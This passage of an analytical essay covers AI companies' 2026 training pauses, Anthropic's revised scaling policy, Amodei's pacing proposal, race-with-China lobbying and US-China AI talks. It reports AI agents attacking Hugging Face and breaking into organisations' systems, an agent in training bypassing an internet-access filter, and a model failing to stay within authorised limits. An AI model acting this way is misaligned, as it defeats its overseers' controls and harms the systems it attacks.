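Anthropic had other reasons for the change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the admission would trigger expensive measures or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if others did not make similar ones. A pause would also have cost Anthropic, which was growing fast, a lot of revenue.

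Anthropic acknowledged in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so the new policy records what Anthropic expected to do under pressure. The table of contents in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still listed the appendix on competitors in July, just before events tested it.

### Companies that paused anyway

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out that month's attack on Hugging Face. It then paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. The pause lasted two weeks for the part that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

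Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, Anthropic said that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It did this even though it had given up its general promise to pause six months earlier.

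These pauses were short and partial. Two weeks is about a thirteenth of a six-month lead over China. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after classifying it as the company's first model at the highest level of cyber risk, though it kept the most dangerous abilities from ordinary users. A company whose agents have just attacked another business also has plenty of ordinary reasons to stop and look for the fault. OpenAI soon faced a Senate inquiry, and Gioino notes that Altman and the company were already defendants in several lawsuits over safety.

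OpenAI's next pause is harder to dismiss. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed a filter meant to limit its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

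Three days before that date, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, which went to the top of Artificial Analysis's index. OpenAI stopped without a fixed end date while its main rival was moving ahead. This counts against the claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to hold back alone, though it doesn't show that OpenAI would have accepted losing its place permanently.

A few days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* described a more expensive decision. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Few businesses want to buy an agent like that, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold it back. It could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

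A better test would be whether a company holds back a dangerous model when customers can't see its faults. If a company released such a model to stay ahead, outsiders might never find out, whereas companies have good reason to publicise their pauses. The public record therefore probably makes them look more careful than they are.

A company can also pause without believing that AI progress should slow down generally. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Mark Zuckerberg cited Meta's own delay while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down.

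### Calls to slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said, "I would prefer that," but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh take these answers as a sign that companies would slow down if their rivals did.

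The answers don't quite establish that, because companies in a prisoner's dilemma could honestly give the same ones. To tell which game the companies are in, someone would have to ask Hassabis what he would do if he were certain that everyone else had paused and that nobody could detect cheating. Making the statements also required no sacrifice, since no such pause was on offer.

By September, Amodei was offering something more concrete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warned that in 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. He proposed three steps:

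- Every leading company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they could check its training as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
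- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Admitting outsiders is a real risk for both companies, because the outsiders may find embarrassing problems and report them. But only the second step would oblige either company to slow down, and each can wait for the others before taking it.

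As Bauschard explains, Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. If American companies could reach some dangerous capability in 12 months at full speed and China would reach it in 18, they could work at two-thirds of full speed and arrive at the same time as China.

This limit doesn't fit well with the rest of his plan. The extra year or two of safety work he hopes for is two to four times the current lead. He would widen the lead by restricting chips and preventing theft. But according to Kumari, he expects this to take effect over three to five years, while the botnet he fears could be less than a year away. The plan would be easier to carry out if ChinaTalk is right that Chinese companies would also slow down for lack of American work to copy, or if *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) is right that a ninefold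 advantage in computing power matters more than a few months of research.

Amodei, quoted by Bauschard, gives two reasons for the limit, writing that Chinese projects would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided a disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. The first reason is fear of a careless rival, and the second is fear of losing the race. Of all the cases here, this comes closest to an open statement that a company leader would accept more danger because losing would be so bad, though it doesn't show how much more.

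Bauschard finds a contradiction in it. When Amodei writes about safety, he fears that AI will escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes that the same systems will obey the Chinese government. The two fears can coexist if both outcomes are possible. But the more likely AI is to escape human control, the less China would gain by winning, and the weaker the second reason becomes.

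Critics looked for a commercial motive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees that commercial races are dangerous but doesn't want the industry to police itself. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions the theory that Amodei's essay was a marketing ploy, and reports that China's *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to hold China back.

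A leader gains more than its followers from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position, so the proposal is weak evidence of self-sacrifice. But this doesn't show that Amodei invented the danger, because a sincerely worried leader would make the same proposal.

### The race as a lobbying argument

Companies have cited the race with China for many purposes besides safety. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues trace this history in a paper, which one of them summarises in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (Transformer). In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The data company Scale AI and the software company Palantir cited the Chinese threat to argue for more military spending on AI, and both won large contracts from the Department of Defense.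 The department's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to Trump with the message "America Must Win the AI War". By November 2026, the technology had changed, Wang had moved to run AI at Meta, and his emphasis was different. VOA quotes an essay in which he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

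Lobbyists also cited the race with China to argue against AI regulation by American states. The head of a trade group, quoted in Lawfare, called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws "important in the race against China". But the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban from a bill, so the argument doesn't always persuade politicians, even those who use it themselves.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that some people who talk about the race believe in it. Their evidence that companies profited from the idea is a reason to discount what those companies say about the rewards of winning, but it can't show that the companies are wrong or insincere. Aschenbrenner, for instance, started an investment fund that Transformer puts at more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres. He clearly expects a huge expansion of AI, but those investments could pay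 off whoever wins.

Decisions that cost money are better evidence than speeches. After 2021, according to Transformer, the idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage became popular in Washington. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, at some cost to American chip companies. Officials therefore seem to have thought the lead worth paying for, although ordinary military rivalry would also justify keeping the best chips from an opponent. (Transformer's main funder also supported two of the think tanks that, by its account, shaped this policy.)

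### Trump's position and the White House accord

Trump has been at least as determined as Biden to win, but he doesn't describe himself as accepting a large risk to do so. He called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy" (Mint, *Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI*) and fear of AI a "hoax" (The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*). If he means this, we can learn little about W from his policy, because someone who sees almost no danger in racing should race even for a small prize.

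Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has come closer to describing a winner-take-all race, saying that if China led in AI, "nothing else would matter". But VOA notes that the administration has licensed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. A government that was sure second place was worthless would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help it catch up. The sales make more sense if the administration expects the contest to last for years and thinks they will keep China dependent on American technology or help in trade talks.

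In mid-September, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. On 29 September, he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to Forbes and the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

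The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, and it covers only those that signed. The prize had not changed in those two weeks, so the most likely explanation for Trump's shift is political. Agents had attacked real targets, AI executives were asking for rules, and an accord let him respond without slowing anyone down. Signing required little of the companies and may have made compulsory rules less likely. But OpenAI had publicly asked for mandatory national rules earlier that month. A company would want rules that bound everyone if it feared less careful rivals, or if it was large and could afford compliance more easily than a small company.

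### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

A few days before the accord, the United States and China agreed to regular talks on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. But the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them the "AI Dialogue".

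Before the next meeting, Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each side alert the other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). None of these aims would slow AI development in either country. Kumari describes a series of possible steps in Amodei's essay, from bans on certain dangerous uses to shared testing, a global standards body and perhaps a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The talks had reached only the early steps. Amodei thinks a broad limit on the pace of development would be much harder, because each side could gain so much by cheating.

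Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds the Chinese news agency's account, in which Xi spoke of working together to keep AI under human control. According to VOA, the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The agreement goes further than the written understanding of November 2024, in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

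Each government already has a reason to keep control of its own weapons, so neither gives up much by making this promise. Rivals often make such agreements while they keep competing. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles for decades. At the time of the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the United States would continue to restrict advanced chips, and Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Both governments were willing to reduce the danger of an accident as long as doing so didn't affect who was ahead.
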